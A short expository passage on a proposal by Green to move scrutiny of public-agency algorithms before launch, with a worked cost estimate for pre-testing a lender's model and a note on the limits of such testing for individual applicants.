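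Green proposes moving much of the scrutiny to the period before launch. A public agency would have to justify using an algorithm, show evidence that any planned human oversight works, and win public approval before it could start. This could delay a launch by months, but it wouldn't lengthen later decisions. Testing the lender's model on 5,000 past applications, at half an hour each, would take 2,500 hours once, less than a sixth of the hours that careful review of every case takes each day. Such a test can reveal that a model misjudges people who have recently moved house, but it can't correct a mistake in one applicant's file, so that applicant still needs someone to ask for a correction.
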